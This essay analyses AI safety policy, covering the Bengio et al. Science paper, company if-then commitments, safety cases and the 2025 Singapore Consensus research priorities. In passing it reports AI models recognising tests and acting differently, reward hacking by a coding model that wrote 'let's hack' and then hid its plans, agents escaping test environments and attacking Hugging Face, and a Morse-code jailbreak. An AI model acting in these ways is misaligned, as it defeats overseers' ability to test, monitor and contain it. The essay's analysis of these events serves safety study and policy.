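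The authors acknowledge that tests can't reliably rule out dangerous capabilities. A strict regulator might therefore reject every safety case for a powerful system, while a lenient one might accept cases that prove little. The authors would presumably accept the first outcome, since they think developers who can't show a system is safe shouldn't build it. They add that the method is politically workable because weak systems are easy to show safe. Someone who expects AI to stall can support the rule because they think it will seldom stop a developer.

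#### If-then commitments

Laws take time, so the authors ask companies to make if-then commitments in the meantime. A company might promise, for instance, that if its model can carry out a serious cyberattack unaided, it will secure the model against theft by foreign governments before releasing it. The authors want the promises to be detailed and open to independent scrutiny. They propose the same structure for regulation, with strict rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities and relax if progress slows.

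If-then commitments handle disagreement better than the vague wording of 2017, because people who expect rapid progress and people who don't can agree on the same rule, and the rule still specifies exactly what a company must do. But if a test fails to detect a capability, the company never starts the promised measures, whereas a safety case at least requires the developer to argue that the tests were good enough. Companies also choose their own thresholds and, until there are laws, can revise them.

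#### Liability, licences and the power to stop

The authors want developers to be legally responsible for harms they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented. In the final version, this includes harms from releasing a powerful system whose behaviour the developers knew they couldn't predict, so a company couldn't use its ignorance as a defence. Liability encourages caution only up to a point, though, because no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions.

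For exceptionally capable future systems, such as ones that could escape human control, the authors argue that governments should be ready to license development, restrict the systems' roles in society, require security that can withstand state-backed hackers, and halt development or deployment. They ask governments to build the ability to impose a halt, whereas the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 letter called for an immediate one.

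Licensing drew the clearest public objection. Some developers and commentators warned that it would favour large companies, which can afford the paperwork. Bengio told TIME that this was "completely false", because only companies building the largest and most capable models would need a licence. He was more worried that those companies would weaken the legislation. Russell called the idea that big companies wanted regulation to shut out small ones "utter nonsense on stilts". He said that sandwich shops face more regulation than AI companies, yet tens of thousands of cafes and restaurants open every year.

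Bengio's answer works for the great majority of small companies, which would never come near the threshold. It works less well for a newcomer trying to catch up with the leaders, because the newcomer would have to pay for a licence and a safety case before earning anything from a frontier model. Russell's comparison doesn't help, because a cafe's permits cost little and a safety case might not. Still, a company able to spend $100 million on a training run can probably afford to document the model's safety, and the authors wanted to keep out competitors that can't.

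## What became of the Science paper's recommendations

By late 2026, AI companies had adopted versions of several measures that Bengio and colleagues asked for in 2024, and lawmakers had made a few of them compulsory. The request that one-third of AI research budgets go to safety has had the least visible effect. The strongest evidence that the Science paper contributed to any of these measures is their resemblance to its recommendations.

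### Spending

No leading developer is known to have published the share of its research budget that it spends on safety, and no government is known to have adopted the one-third target. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, divides the spending of Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, into computing for research, other computing, staff and everything else, with no separate category for safety. Epoch's press sources suggest that Anthropic had total expenses of about $9.7 billion in 2025 and spent $4.1 billion on training its models. If its research budget consisted only of training, one-third would be almost $1.4 billion.

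Another outside estimate of safety work comes from Olson (2026), *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, which made a rough count of staff and concluded that the people working on safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. If that means 300 people at $1 million a year each, the total is $300 million, less than a quarter of what the one-third target would require from Anthropic alone. This leaves out the researchers' computing power, which could easily cost more than their salaries.

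*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, a post on an online forum, counts publications instead. It describes collecting the titles of companies' research, having a Google language model sort them into safety, capabilities and other work, and estimating how each company's safety share changed over time. The post warns against comparing Google DeepMind with OpenAI or Anthropic, since adding a paper to an index is different from putting a blog post on the company's front page. Even with better data, the share of titles would not show the share of spending, because a company could publish all its safety work and keep its most expensive capabilities research secret. There may also be less information to base such estimates on, as Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that leading developers were disclosing less.

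Anthropic has moved some staff in the direction the *Science* paper recommended. By November 2026 it had transferred dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety, security and related work, and was transferring more than 100 others, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). It could reverse this at any time. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the Centre for the Governance of AI, point out that the company could have committed to a minimum level of staffing or investment in its safety goals, but didn't.

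### If-then commitments

If-then commitments spread much further, but they had started to spread before the paper existed. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, says in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that it introduced the idea in 2023 and that a company first tried such a policy that September. That policy was Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released a month before Bengio and colleagues posted the first version of their paper. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months.

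At the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024, one day after the Science paper appeared, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks of this kind. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. Twelve companies now have a framework.

The authors had asked for commitments that were detailed and open to independent scrutiny. The frameworks are disappointing by that standard. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute concluded that the frameworks "have weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and a clear statement of who decides. The Institute considered Anthropic's framework comparatively detailed, but urged the company to reverse changes it had made in February.

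Those changes are the best test so far of how far a voluntary commitment can be relied on. Anthropic's original policy, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fell behind. The exception at first covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened it to let Anthropic relax its precautions if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections.

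Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, published on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause. Anthropic had previously started from strict measures and could loosen them if its competitors were lax. It now starts from weaker measures and strengthens them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. It kept its existing protections, but it no longer promises to adopt alone the security needed to stop state-backed hackers. The policy instead recommends such security for the whole industry. Bengio and colleagues had wanted governments to be ready to require it for exceptionally capable systems.

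Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the new policy. One was that it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic also said some of the stricter safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve, citing a RAND report that described the highest level of security as "currently not possible".

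The company's other main reason was that less careful developers could take the lead if it stopped and others did not. It also argued, according to Williams and Freund, that the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, since doing so would trigger expensive precautions or even a pause.

Bengio and colleagues had anticipated much of this. They warned that tests could not reliably rule out dangerous capabilities, and that without research breakthroughs a careful developer might fall behind competitors willing to take more risks. They proposed if-then commitments only as a stopgap until regulations were complete. Anthropic's complaint that governments have moved slowly is therefore fair, since the rest of the plan was not carried out, although the complaint also suits a company that wants to keep training models.

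Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, then came to think that an honest policy was better than a promise Anthropic would not keep. They had never expected the company to pause, and they valued its new Risk Reports, which it will publish every three to six months and which also cover some models it uses only internally. They worried that other companies would weaken their own commitments without offering anything in return. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its word. Both views are reasonable, because the exception had always made the pledge conditional, but Anthropic let people believe it was firmer. By 26 May, the company had issued three more versions of the policy, which suggests that outsiders should treat any version as a description of its current intentions.

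OpenAI and Anthropic did pause or postpone training later in the year, with or without a pledge. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused training of its leading models after an unreleased one escaped its test environment. OpenAI paused again in September after another incident. In November, Anthropic postponed the early training of its next model by at least six weeks. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the company said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it wanted the time for staffing and technical changes.

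This is better than a pessimist would have predicted in February. But under an if-then commitment, a company is supposed to decide in advance what it will do, so that it doesn't have to decide under commercial pressure. In these cases, the companies decided when to stop and will decide when they have done enough to resume.

The idea of tying rules to capabilities has survived, and companies now ask governments for such rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote on OpenAI's behalf that the company wanted mandatory, "capability-based" national regulation. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reported that in November OpenAI's leaders proposed requiring new safeguards before AI systems cross each of a series of thresholds. Bengio and colleagues had proposed regulation with this structure.

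### Safety cases

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that "structured safety documentation should be required" before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It stopped short of requiring full safety cases, which it called an "aspirational north star", because it doubted that anyone could yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

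OpenAI's training safety procedure is fairly demanding, as Bu Shuqing describes it in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The team that wants to train a model writes an argument that doing so is safe. Someone from another team writes a dissenting report, looking for weaknesses in the argument and assessing the risk independently, and the training team has to respond. The case goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. If a new security flaw later undermines the argument, the company is supposed to have a plan ready to pause all the affected training.

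A veto for each reviewer is stricter than a majority vote, since one person's objection can stop the run, but all the reviewers with a veto work for OpenAI. The Science paper has a government set the acceptable level of risk. OpenAI's guidelines would let auditors check the evidence, but the company still decides how much risk to accept. They are also narrower, covering reinforcement learning but not the use of the finished model inside or outside the company, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

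According to OpenAI's own account in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases by 18 November, and its requirements were slowing down releases. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz responded to the September guidelines. He thought that they might not be enough, but that fully carrying them out would be a huge improvement.

Anthropic has moved in the opposite direction on one point. Under its old policy, once a model could do all the work of a junior researcher at the company, Anthropic had to make an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 of the policy removed both the threshold and the requirement. The company now recommends that all developers provide a "strong argument" at a higher threshold, where AI would compress two years of progress into one.

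Researchers are still working out what a good safety case for AI would look like. In March 2026, Feakins, Habli and Morgan called the debate "nascent" in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* and proposed to rethink its foundations. They define a safety case as an argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy "in a given context". This is hard to show for a general-purpose model because people will use it in contexts the developer never considered.

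### Reporting, outside audits and licences

Lawmakers have acted more on the paper's calls for more information than on its other recommendations. EU law requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and the accompanying code of practice also calls for outside evaluation in many cases. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state and protects certain employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

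These duties fall well short of the on-site access that Bengio and colleagues wanted auditors to have from the start of development. Anthropic's voluntary practice may come closer than the law does. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs the company, says it has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have access similar to an employee's. He also wants legislation to require them. For now, a company can probably remove evaluators it finds inconvenient.

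The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) observed that one developer's proposal for regulation assumed a new industry of private assessors would do the auditing. It suggested that a government team could be faster and more independent, since there were only about five leading developers to assess. The institute also thought that liability for severe harm would give the other duties their force, but that the proposal had reduced liability to a single principle and left the difficult drafting to lawmakers. The Science paper treated liability almost as briefly.

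Licensing has made less progress. The EU, California and New York laws do not require developers to get a licence before training a powerful model. The closest recent proposal is Amodei's, under which government agencies or licensed private organisations would test models and a regulator could ban the release of any that were too dangerous. It would license the private testers rather than the developers, but it would still give the government a power to stop a release, which is a large part of what Bengio and colleagues wanted from licensing.

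### Why the dates don't show influence

The Seoul commitments were announced a day after the Science paper came out, so governments and companies could hardly have drafted them in response to it. If the paper influenced the commitments, it must have been through the version posted seven months earlier.

But that version was one of many similar requests. In the same week of October 2023, the UK government published a paper on emerging safety practices, suggesting that companies set risk thresholds, specify the precautions for each, and be prepared to pause if those precautions were not in place. METR was promoting the same idea, and Anthropic already had such a policy. Safety cases also had other advocates. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argued for them five months after the Science paper, and engineers in other industries had used them for decades.

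If a company would have published a framework after Seoul even without the Science paper, the framework is not evidence of the paper's influence. Better evidence would be something the company was unlikely to do without the paper. Adopting the recommended one-third budget share would be ideal, because the fraction is so specific that the company would almost certainly have got it from the paper or from someone repeating it. However, this recommendation has had the fewest visible results.

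Anthropic credits its own policy with encouraging competitors to adopt frameworks and with helping to inform the laws in California, New York and the EU. Williams and Freund agree that company frameworks served as a foundation for those laws. Neither account mentions the Science paper. Anthropic has an obvious interest in claiming credit, so its silence doesn't prove that the paper had no effect. Still, Anthropic's policy came first, which fits its account well.

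Legal requirements are an even simpler explanation for the most recent documents, since a company that has to comply with a law doesn't need a journal article to persuade it. In May 2026, OpenAI published a governance framework to explain how its practices align with California's law and the EU's code of practice (OpenAI, 2026).

The recommendations may still have had influence through the people who wrote the paper. Anca Dragan went to Google DeepMind, Gillian Hadfield had advised OpenAI, and Bengio advised governments through the International AI Safety Report. They probably made the paper's case in private, but they could have done so without writing it, so there is no way to separate the paper's influence from their own.

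### How the warnings have held up

The paper's forecasts are easier to test than its influence. It warned that judging a model by its behaviour might fail, because an advanced system could behave differently during testing. In 2024, the evidence for this came mostly from theory and from models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave.

Better evidence came in September 2025 from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. They trained models not to take "covert actions", such as secretly breaking rules or withholding information from users. In a wide range of tests, the training reduced the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%. However, the models' written reasoning often showed that they had recognised they were being tested, and the researchers found that this recognition made covert actions less common. Some of the reduction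 may therefore have come from models recognising the tests, and that part would not carry over to ordinary use.

The researchers had built the tests to tempt the models, so 13% is not an estimate of how often o3 deceived its users. The study also does not show that any model was hiding a long-term plan. It does support Bengio and colleagues' narrower claim that good behaviour under test is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. In its September 2026 guidelines, OpenAI tells developers to track how often models recognise tests and to set a level at which this recognition blocks further progress.

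Tests can also miss problems without any such recognition. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model the company had trained to work on long tasks. Employees who used it saw failures that existing tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access, built new tests from what it had learned, and added monitoring before restoring limited use.

The *Science* paper warned more broadly about AI systems acting on their own in ways that people did not intend and could not stop. Since July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have all reported cases in which models under test did things their developers had not foreseen or had forbidden, according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA*. Some reached the internet and broke into outside systems. In the best-known case, OpenAI agents taking part in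 a security evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the evaluation was scored.

That finding fits unusually well with Bengio and colleagues' premise that a capable system may pursue its reward in ways nobody intended. Two years after the paper, a failure of this kind had affected another company's computers.

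The reported incidents also weaken the objection, made by critics of the paper in 2024, that there was no evidence of AI systems escaping their developers' control. Critics can still say there is no evidence of systems escaping for long. That distinction matters because the paper's most alarming claim was that people could lose control permanently, and failures that people detected and contained can't confirm it. The developers were able to stop the agents, and the incidents had not had serious consequences by the end of November. But they occurred during tests at some of the best-resourced companies in the field, which had strong reasons to keep their models contained and failed to do so.

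## The 2025 Singapore Consensus: drafting, contributors and content

While the Science paper was in progress, several of its authors were meeting AI scientists from China to agree on joint statements. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao convened the first of these International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in October 2023 with Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu who had moved to Tsinghua University in Beijing. According to the signatory lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, six of the eight people who planned the Singapore Consensus, and two Singaporean officials who contributed to it, had signed at least one dialogue statement before the Singapore meeting.

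### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Each dialogue ended with a short statement that combined demands on governments with requests for research. The first took place at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, shortly before governments met at Bletchley. Its 19 signatories asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, and asked governments to fund academic and non-profit research in at least the same proportion. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley published the text in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). The Science paper gives the same fraction, but not independently, since six of the Ditchley signatories co-wrote it.

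IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), issued in Beijing in March 2024, proposed five red lines that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without explicit human approval. It also called for research on how to test whether a system could cross a red line, so that the tests would exist before the danger became real. This was its most important research request, because some of the red lines were too vague to enforce. For example, one prohibited systems from "unduly" increasing their own power, which nobody can test for without first defining "unduly".

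The scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials the next day. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, the organisers' account, reports that the officials expressed enthusiasm, but this is weak evidence of anything beyond a friendly meeting.

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, issued in Venice in September 2024, mainly requested research on verification: methods that would let a government check a developer's safety claims, and perhaps eventually another government's. To keep this research independent, the statement called for many governments and philanthropists to fund it. It also asked states to treat AI safety as an area of cooperation, separate from their competition over AI capabilities. The Singapore Consensus contains a similar idea.

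The Shanghai dialogue took place in July 2025, two months after the Singapore Consensus came out. Its signatories asked for investment in AI that is safe by design, meaning that developers build safety in from the start rather than adding it later. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter from an organisation whose head signed the statement, earlier statements had treated the dangers as mostly in the future, but the Shanghai signatories thought some existing systems could already undermine their creators' efforts to control them. At a fifth dialogue, in London in April 2026, signatories warned that groups with limited technical skill might have some state-level hacking methods within a year, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

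Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) argues that dialogue between scientists can "depoliticize" the subject when governments disagree. Some evidence from China supports this. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the presence of leading Chinese figures in international forums helped legitimise AI safety as a potential policy priority in China. Its examples are the Bletchley summit and the one-sentence statement on extinction, so this is only indirect evidence about the dialogues.

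The dialogue statements were also political. In Beijing, the signatories wanted a country's access to global markets to depend on whether its AI regulations met international standards. Twenty or thirty individuals can sign such a demand, but a government that wants American and Chinese researchers at the same conference would find it much harder to co-write one.

### How the text came together

The Singapore planners wrote about research instead. All eight worked at universities or university-linked institutes: Bengio and Tegan Maharaj at Mila, Russell and Dawn Song at Berkeley, Zhang and Lan Xue at Tsinghua, Max Tegmark at MIT, and Luke Ong at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. They prepared a consultation draft by combining the International AI Safety Report with 13 existing research agendas, which they list in *The Singapore Consensus* (2025). Three of the agendas came from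 AI companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI) and two from government bodies. Another was the Science paper. Its inclusion is firmer evidence of influence than any resemblance between the paper and a company's policy, although six of the planners had co-written the paper and so already agreed with it.

The planners sent a draft of *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* to all conference participants. More than 100 people from 11 countries discussed it on 26 April 2025, and the writers revised it over several rounds of written and spoken comments. They published it on 8 May, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's page on the document.

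Twelve days is enough time to fix wording and add topics, but hardly enough to rethink a document of this size. The structure was probably settled before anyone arrived, since each of the three areas corresponds to a section of the International AI Safety Report. The Singapore Consensus mentions no competing versions like those drafted at Asilomar, and it doesn't list rejected suggestions.

Singapore's government hosted the conference and helped write the consensus through two of the five coordinators, who came from its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). The other three coordinators were Tegmark, Sören Mindermann of Mila and Stephen Casper of MIT. *Strengthening global AI Safety*, a post by IMDA officials on an OECD website, explains their interest. Southeast Asia is adopting AI quickly, and they consider trustworthy AI "a prerequisite for long-term adoption and success".

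The introduction to the Singapore Consensus has the same emphasis. Its opening paragraph is about helping people to "embrace AI with confidence" and leaving "maximal space for innovation". Bengio and colleagues had been far more alarmed in Science a year earlier, although several of the same people worked on both texts. The host was probably partly responsible for the milder tone, which would also have suited the companies that attended.

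The Singapore Consensus names people at the front as individual contributors, not signatories, so an official from the EU AI Office could comment on the draft without committing the EU to anything. This makes it easy to attend, but a contributor would be listed even if the writers rejected all of their suggestions.

### Who contributed

The document names 106 individual contributors. Seven of the planners appear only in a separate list, which brings the total to 113 people. Sorting them by the first employer given for each produces roughly these numbers:

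| Type of employer | People |
|---|---|
| University or university-linked institute | 37 |
| Non-profit or think tank | 26 |
| Government or intergovernmental body | 21 |
| Company or industry association | 20 |
| Public research institute | 9 |

Academics wrote the first draft of the Singapore Consensus but made up only a third of the people who shaped the final version. Some of the listed affiliations are also misleading. For example, Dan Hendrycks is listed under xAI, where he was an adviser, but his main job was running the Center for AI Safety.

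The list gives no countries. Based on employers' headquarters, about 40 people worked for American organisations, 21 for Singaporean ones, 16 for British ones (including four at Google DeepMind), 15 for Chinese ones and eight for Canadian ones. The rest came mainly from France, Japan and South Korea. None of the employers was based in India, Africa or any Southeast Asian country except Singapore, although the IMDA officials had stressed that research should consider their region's needs.

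Eleven contributors came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and xAI, but none came from a large Chinese AI company such as Alibaba, ByteDance or DeepSeek. The Chinese contributors worked for universities, Concordia AI and public institutes, some of which build large models of their own. The gap mattered because the American companies' researchers could say which safety research they would be willing to share with competitors, but their main Chinese competitors weren't there to respond. Contacts with Chinese companies did exist, since the head of the developer Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance had both signed the Beijing red lines.

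### Why the text leaves out policy

The Singapore Consensus covers only technical research on general-purpose AI and excludes research on AI policy. A news report in The Decoder, *100 experts call for more research into the control of AI systems*, describes the omission as intentional. The Consensus gives no reason for it, and says only that technical solutions are necessary but not sufficient, and that safety also depends on how people study and manage risks.

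The most likely reason for the limit is that it made agreement possible. Officials from governments with very different AI laws could all support better tests, but few could have endorsed a text on licensing, even in a personal capacity. The limit also protects the scientists from the complaint Senator Kennedy made about the biologists in 1975.

The Singapore Consensus still includes some policy. It calls for research on risk thresholds, which are levels of risk that oblige a developer to act. Engineers can measure how close a system is to a threshold, but whoever sets the threshold decides how much risk other people should bear.

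### Risk assessment

The three research areas follow a principle of "defence in depth", in which several layers of protection back each other up. Risk assessment gives developers estimates of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. Development covers building systems that behave as intended, and control covers catching the failures that remain.

The most familiar way to assess a system is to audit it by testing it for harmful behaviour. The Singapore Consensus acknowledges that such tests can miss a lot. One system refused to explain how to build bombs until people asked in Morse code, and nobody discovered this until after its release. The Consensus concludes, as Bengio and colleagues had, that current tests can't rule out a harmful capability.

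An uplift study instead measures what people can do with the AI system. One group attempts a task with the system's help and a comparison group attempts it without. If 20% of the comparison group and 30% of the assisted group succeed, the uplift is ten percentage points. But with 20 people in each group, the difference is only four successes against six, which could easily be chance. To have an 80% probability of detecting a difference of this size, researchers would need about 290 people per group. For a task that involves planning a simulated attack, they would have to find about 580 suitable volunteers.

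Impact studies examine the effects of everyday AI use, including those on jobs, privacy and mental health. The Singapore Consensus suggests running some of these studies like drug trials, starting with a small controlled group and expanding gradually. This works for harms that build up slowly enough for researchers to notice them at each stage.

For harms that have never happened, researchers have to rely on structured judgement. The Singapore Consensus recommends borrowing methods from nuclear safety and aviation, such as event trees, in which analysts map the ways an initial failure could develop and estimate the probability of each branch. It also lists the Delphi method, although its own research priorities were not chosen that way.

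All of these methods depend on measurement science, or metrology, which is underdeveloped for AI. The writers distinguish three ways in which a measurement can fail:

- Internal validity: A test may measure something other than the capability, as when a model scores well because it has already seen the questions.
- External validity: A result may not carry over to the real world. A model that solves tidy security puzzles might fail on a messy corporate network.
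- Construct validity: The test may not capture the concept at all. Asking a model to play a liar in a game might measure its acting ability rather than any tendency to deceive.

Better measurement would also be worth money to developers. If a test could understate a dangerous capability by a factor of four, a cautious developer has to stop when the measured level reaches a quarter of the limit. If the error is at most 10%, the developer can continue until the measured level is about nine-tenths of the limit.

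Outside evaluators need access to the systems they test, but that access could also help someone steal a model, a problem the Science paper had left unsolved. The Singapore Consensus calls for "double-blind" evaluation, in which the evaluator runs tests without seeing the model's parameters, the numbers needed to copy it. The developer can't see which tests the evaluator runs, so it can't train the model to pass them. The Singapore Consensus describes the infrastructure for this as feasible but doesn't specify how much access each kind of test requires.

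The last topic in this area is the risk that people lose control of an AI system with no clear way to regain it. Quoting the International AI Safety Report, the Singapore Consensus notes that some experts consider this implausible within the next several years and others consider it likely. It then calls for better ways to measure the risk, which both sides can support. This improves on the vague wording of the Asilomar principles because the measurements might eventually show which side is right.

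### Developing trustworthy systems

This area keeps much of the structure of the 2015 research agenda, which Russell and Tegmark also helped write. It returns to the agenda's questions about building the right system and building the system right, and to Weld and Etzioni's 1994 warning about autonomous agents. The 2015 agenda used an imaginary vacuum cleaner as its example of a badly specified goal, while the Singapore Consensus could cite real systems.

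#### Specifying what the system should do

One company gave a model programming tasks and scored the results automatically. The model found weaknesses in the scoring, wrote "let's hack" in its reasoning, and produced programs that passed the tests without solving the problems. The company wanted working programs but had specified only that they pass the tests. When it trained the model not to make such plans, the model learned to hide them, which made the underlying fault harder to detect.

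The Singapore Consensus calls for methods to find such loopholes before training begins, and to build systems that stay uncertain about what people want and keep learning it. But it describes disagreements between people as "fundamentally unsolvable". Voting and similar procedures can still produce a result that people accept, as they do in politics.

#### Building it

This research covers development from the training data to the finished product. Developers can filter harmful material out of the data, but the effects are hard to predict because studies have found that harmful data sometimes makes the resulting system less safe and sometimes safer. They can also train a model on inputs designed to make it fail, so that it learns to resist them.

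Neither method does much to protect models whose parameters anyone can download, because users can train them further. The Singapore Consensus reports that a few dozen training steps on harmful data are often enough to undo the safeguards. It suggests changing how developers initially train such models, or even teaching the models harmless but false information about dangerous subjects.

The Singapore Consensus also proposes research on building less dangerous systems by leaving out one of three properties: autonomy, generality or intelligence. A system with all three is the hardest to control. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is highly intelligent in one narrow field but isn't autonomous. A robotic lawn mower is autonomous but neither general nor intelligent. People can easily control both.

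This idea is sensible, but a developer that left out autonomy would give up what its customers increasingly want to buy. The same document notes that more powerful agents, which are both autonomous and general, are a core focus of AI developers.

#### Verifying that it works

Verification means gathering evidence that the finished system meets its specification. This includes testing in unfamiliar conditions. For example, a self-driving car that is safe among human drivers may be unsafe among other self-driving cars, which behave slightly differently.

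Formal proof would be stronger, but it still depends on its assumptions, as it did in the 2015 agenda. The Singapore Consensus acknowledges that nobody can yet use such methods to give strong assurances about the most advanced systems.

Researchers can also investigate why a system gave a particular answer. Asking the system is unreliable, because some language models have given a logical argument for an answer they actually picked because of a hint they should have ignored, such as the correct option always being B. The alternative is to study the model's internal workings, but researchers then need a way to check that their methods work. The Singapore Consensus suggests testing them on "model organisms", by analogy with laboratory mice. One team gives a model a hidden fault, and another team tries to find it. A method that fails on a planted fault is unlikely to find a natural one, although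 success on planted faults doesn't guarantee success on others.

### Control after deployment

Control consists of monitoring a system in use and intervening when something goes wrong. The simplest form is checking the system's inputs and outputs. Companies can also watch for users who seem to be planning harm, but most of the users they flag may be innocent. If one user in 10,000 is malicious, a monitor that catches 99% of malicious users and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will, among a million users, flag 99 malicious people and about 10,000 innocent ones. The Singapore Consensus expresses particular concern about blocking researchers who probe a system to report its weaknesses, since they can look very much like attackers.

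Intervention can mean shutting the system down, replacing its output with a safe one, or handing a decision to a person. Switching a system off may be difficult even if it doesn't resist, because if it is driving a car, for example, something else has to take over the driving.

The Singapore Consensus treats systems that might resist control as a separate problem. One proposal is scalable oversight, in which weaker, trusted systems supervise a stronger, untrusted one. For instance, a small model could check a larger one, which checks a still larger one. A group at MIT that included Tegmark has tried to calculate how often such chains would work. If each link in a three-link chain works 90% of the time and failures are independent, the whole chain works only 73% of the time. Assuming independence may be too optimistic, because models that share training data could share blind spots.

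The rest of this area is about society as a whole, including labels that show where AI-generated content came from, shared records of incidents, and research on how institutions could withstand AI failures. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* later moved this last subject into a fourth area.

#### Where the areas overlap

A diagram in the 2025 text shows that the boundaries between areas depend on what counts as "the system". It uses the example of an external filter that blocks questions about biological weapons before they reach a language model. If the system is the language model alone, the filter is a control, because it restrains the system from outside. If the system is the whole product, the filter is part of its design, so research on it belongs under development. (The caption seems to have the wrong area numbers, but this is evidently the intended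 meaning.) Risk assessment applies in either case, because the filter's failure rate has to be measured.

The choice matters because a company could test its product with the filter on, find it safe, and then release the model's parameters for anyone to download. The downloaded model would have no filter, so the test results wouldn't apply to it.

### Areas of mutual interest

The Singapore Consensus argues that competitors should share some safety research out of self-interest. It describes safety research that competitors lose little by sharing as an area of mutual interest. It gives the example of Boeing and Airbus, which compete in the aircraft market but cooperate on safety information and standards. It suggests that AI developers and countries could do the same, because "no organisation or country benefits when AI incidents occur".

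The Singapore Consensus gives examples of how companies could cooperate. They could agree on risk thresholds, share records of serious incidents, and compare how well their risk management procedures work. If one company discovered that a new kind of system could help criminals, it could warn the others.

The aircraft comparison is only partly convincing. An accident can benefit a competitor, as when Airbus overtook Boeing in deliveries in 2019 after two crashes led regulators to ground the 737 MAX. Governments also investigate air crashes and publish the findings, so a manufacturer can't keep a crash secret, whereas in 2025 an AI company could often keep quiet about a failure on its own premises. Unlike a report about a cracked wing, which is of little use to a hijacker, a report on how someone got round an AI system's safeguards could help others do the same.

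The Singapore Consensus took the idea from *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025), published the same month as the conference. Bengio and Mindermann co-wrote that paper, so it isn't independent support, but it is more careful than the summary in the Singapore text. It identifies four risks: joint safety research could make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up, reveal national secrets, or give a partner the chance to sabotage shared tools.

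They also have a better historical example than Boeing and Airbus. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. Both countries wanted fewer accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

Much AI safety research isn't so easy to separate from the technology itself. Training a model on people's judgements of its answers makes it safer, but it also improves the model's performance. Tests for knowledge of biological weapons may require information that governments keep secret. Applying these concerns to some of the research in the Singapore Consensus gives roughly the following picture:

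| Research | What a competitor might gain | What an attacker might gain |
|---|---|---|
| Risk thresholds | Very little | Very little |
| Ways to verify a developer's claims | Little, if the checks keep the model's details private | A chance to plant a weakness in shared tools |
| Records of serious incidents | Warning of a fault it may share | Details of a fault that others haven't fixed |
| Methods for drawing out dangerous capabilities | A better picture of its own models | Help in obtaining those capabilities |
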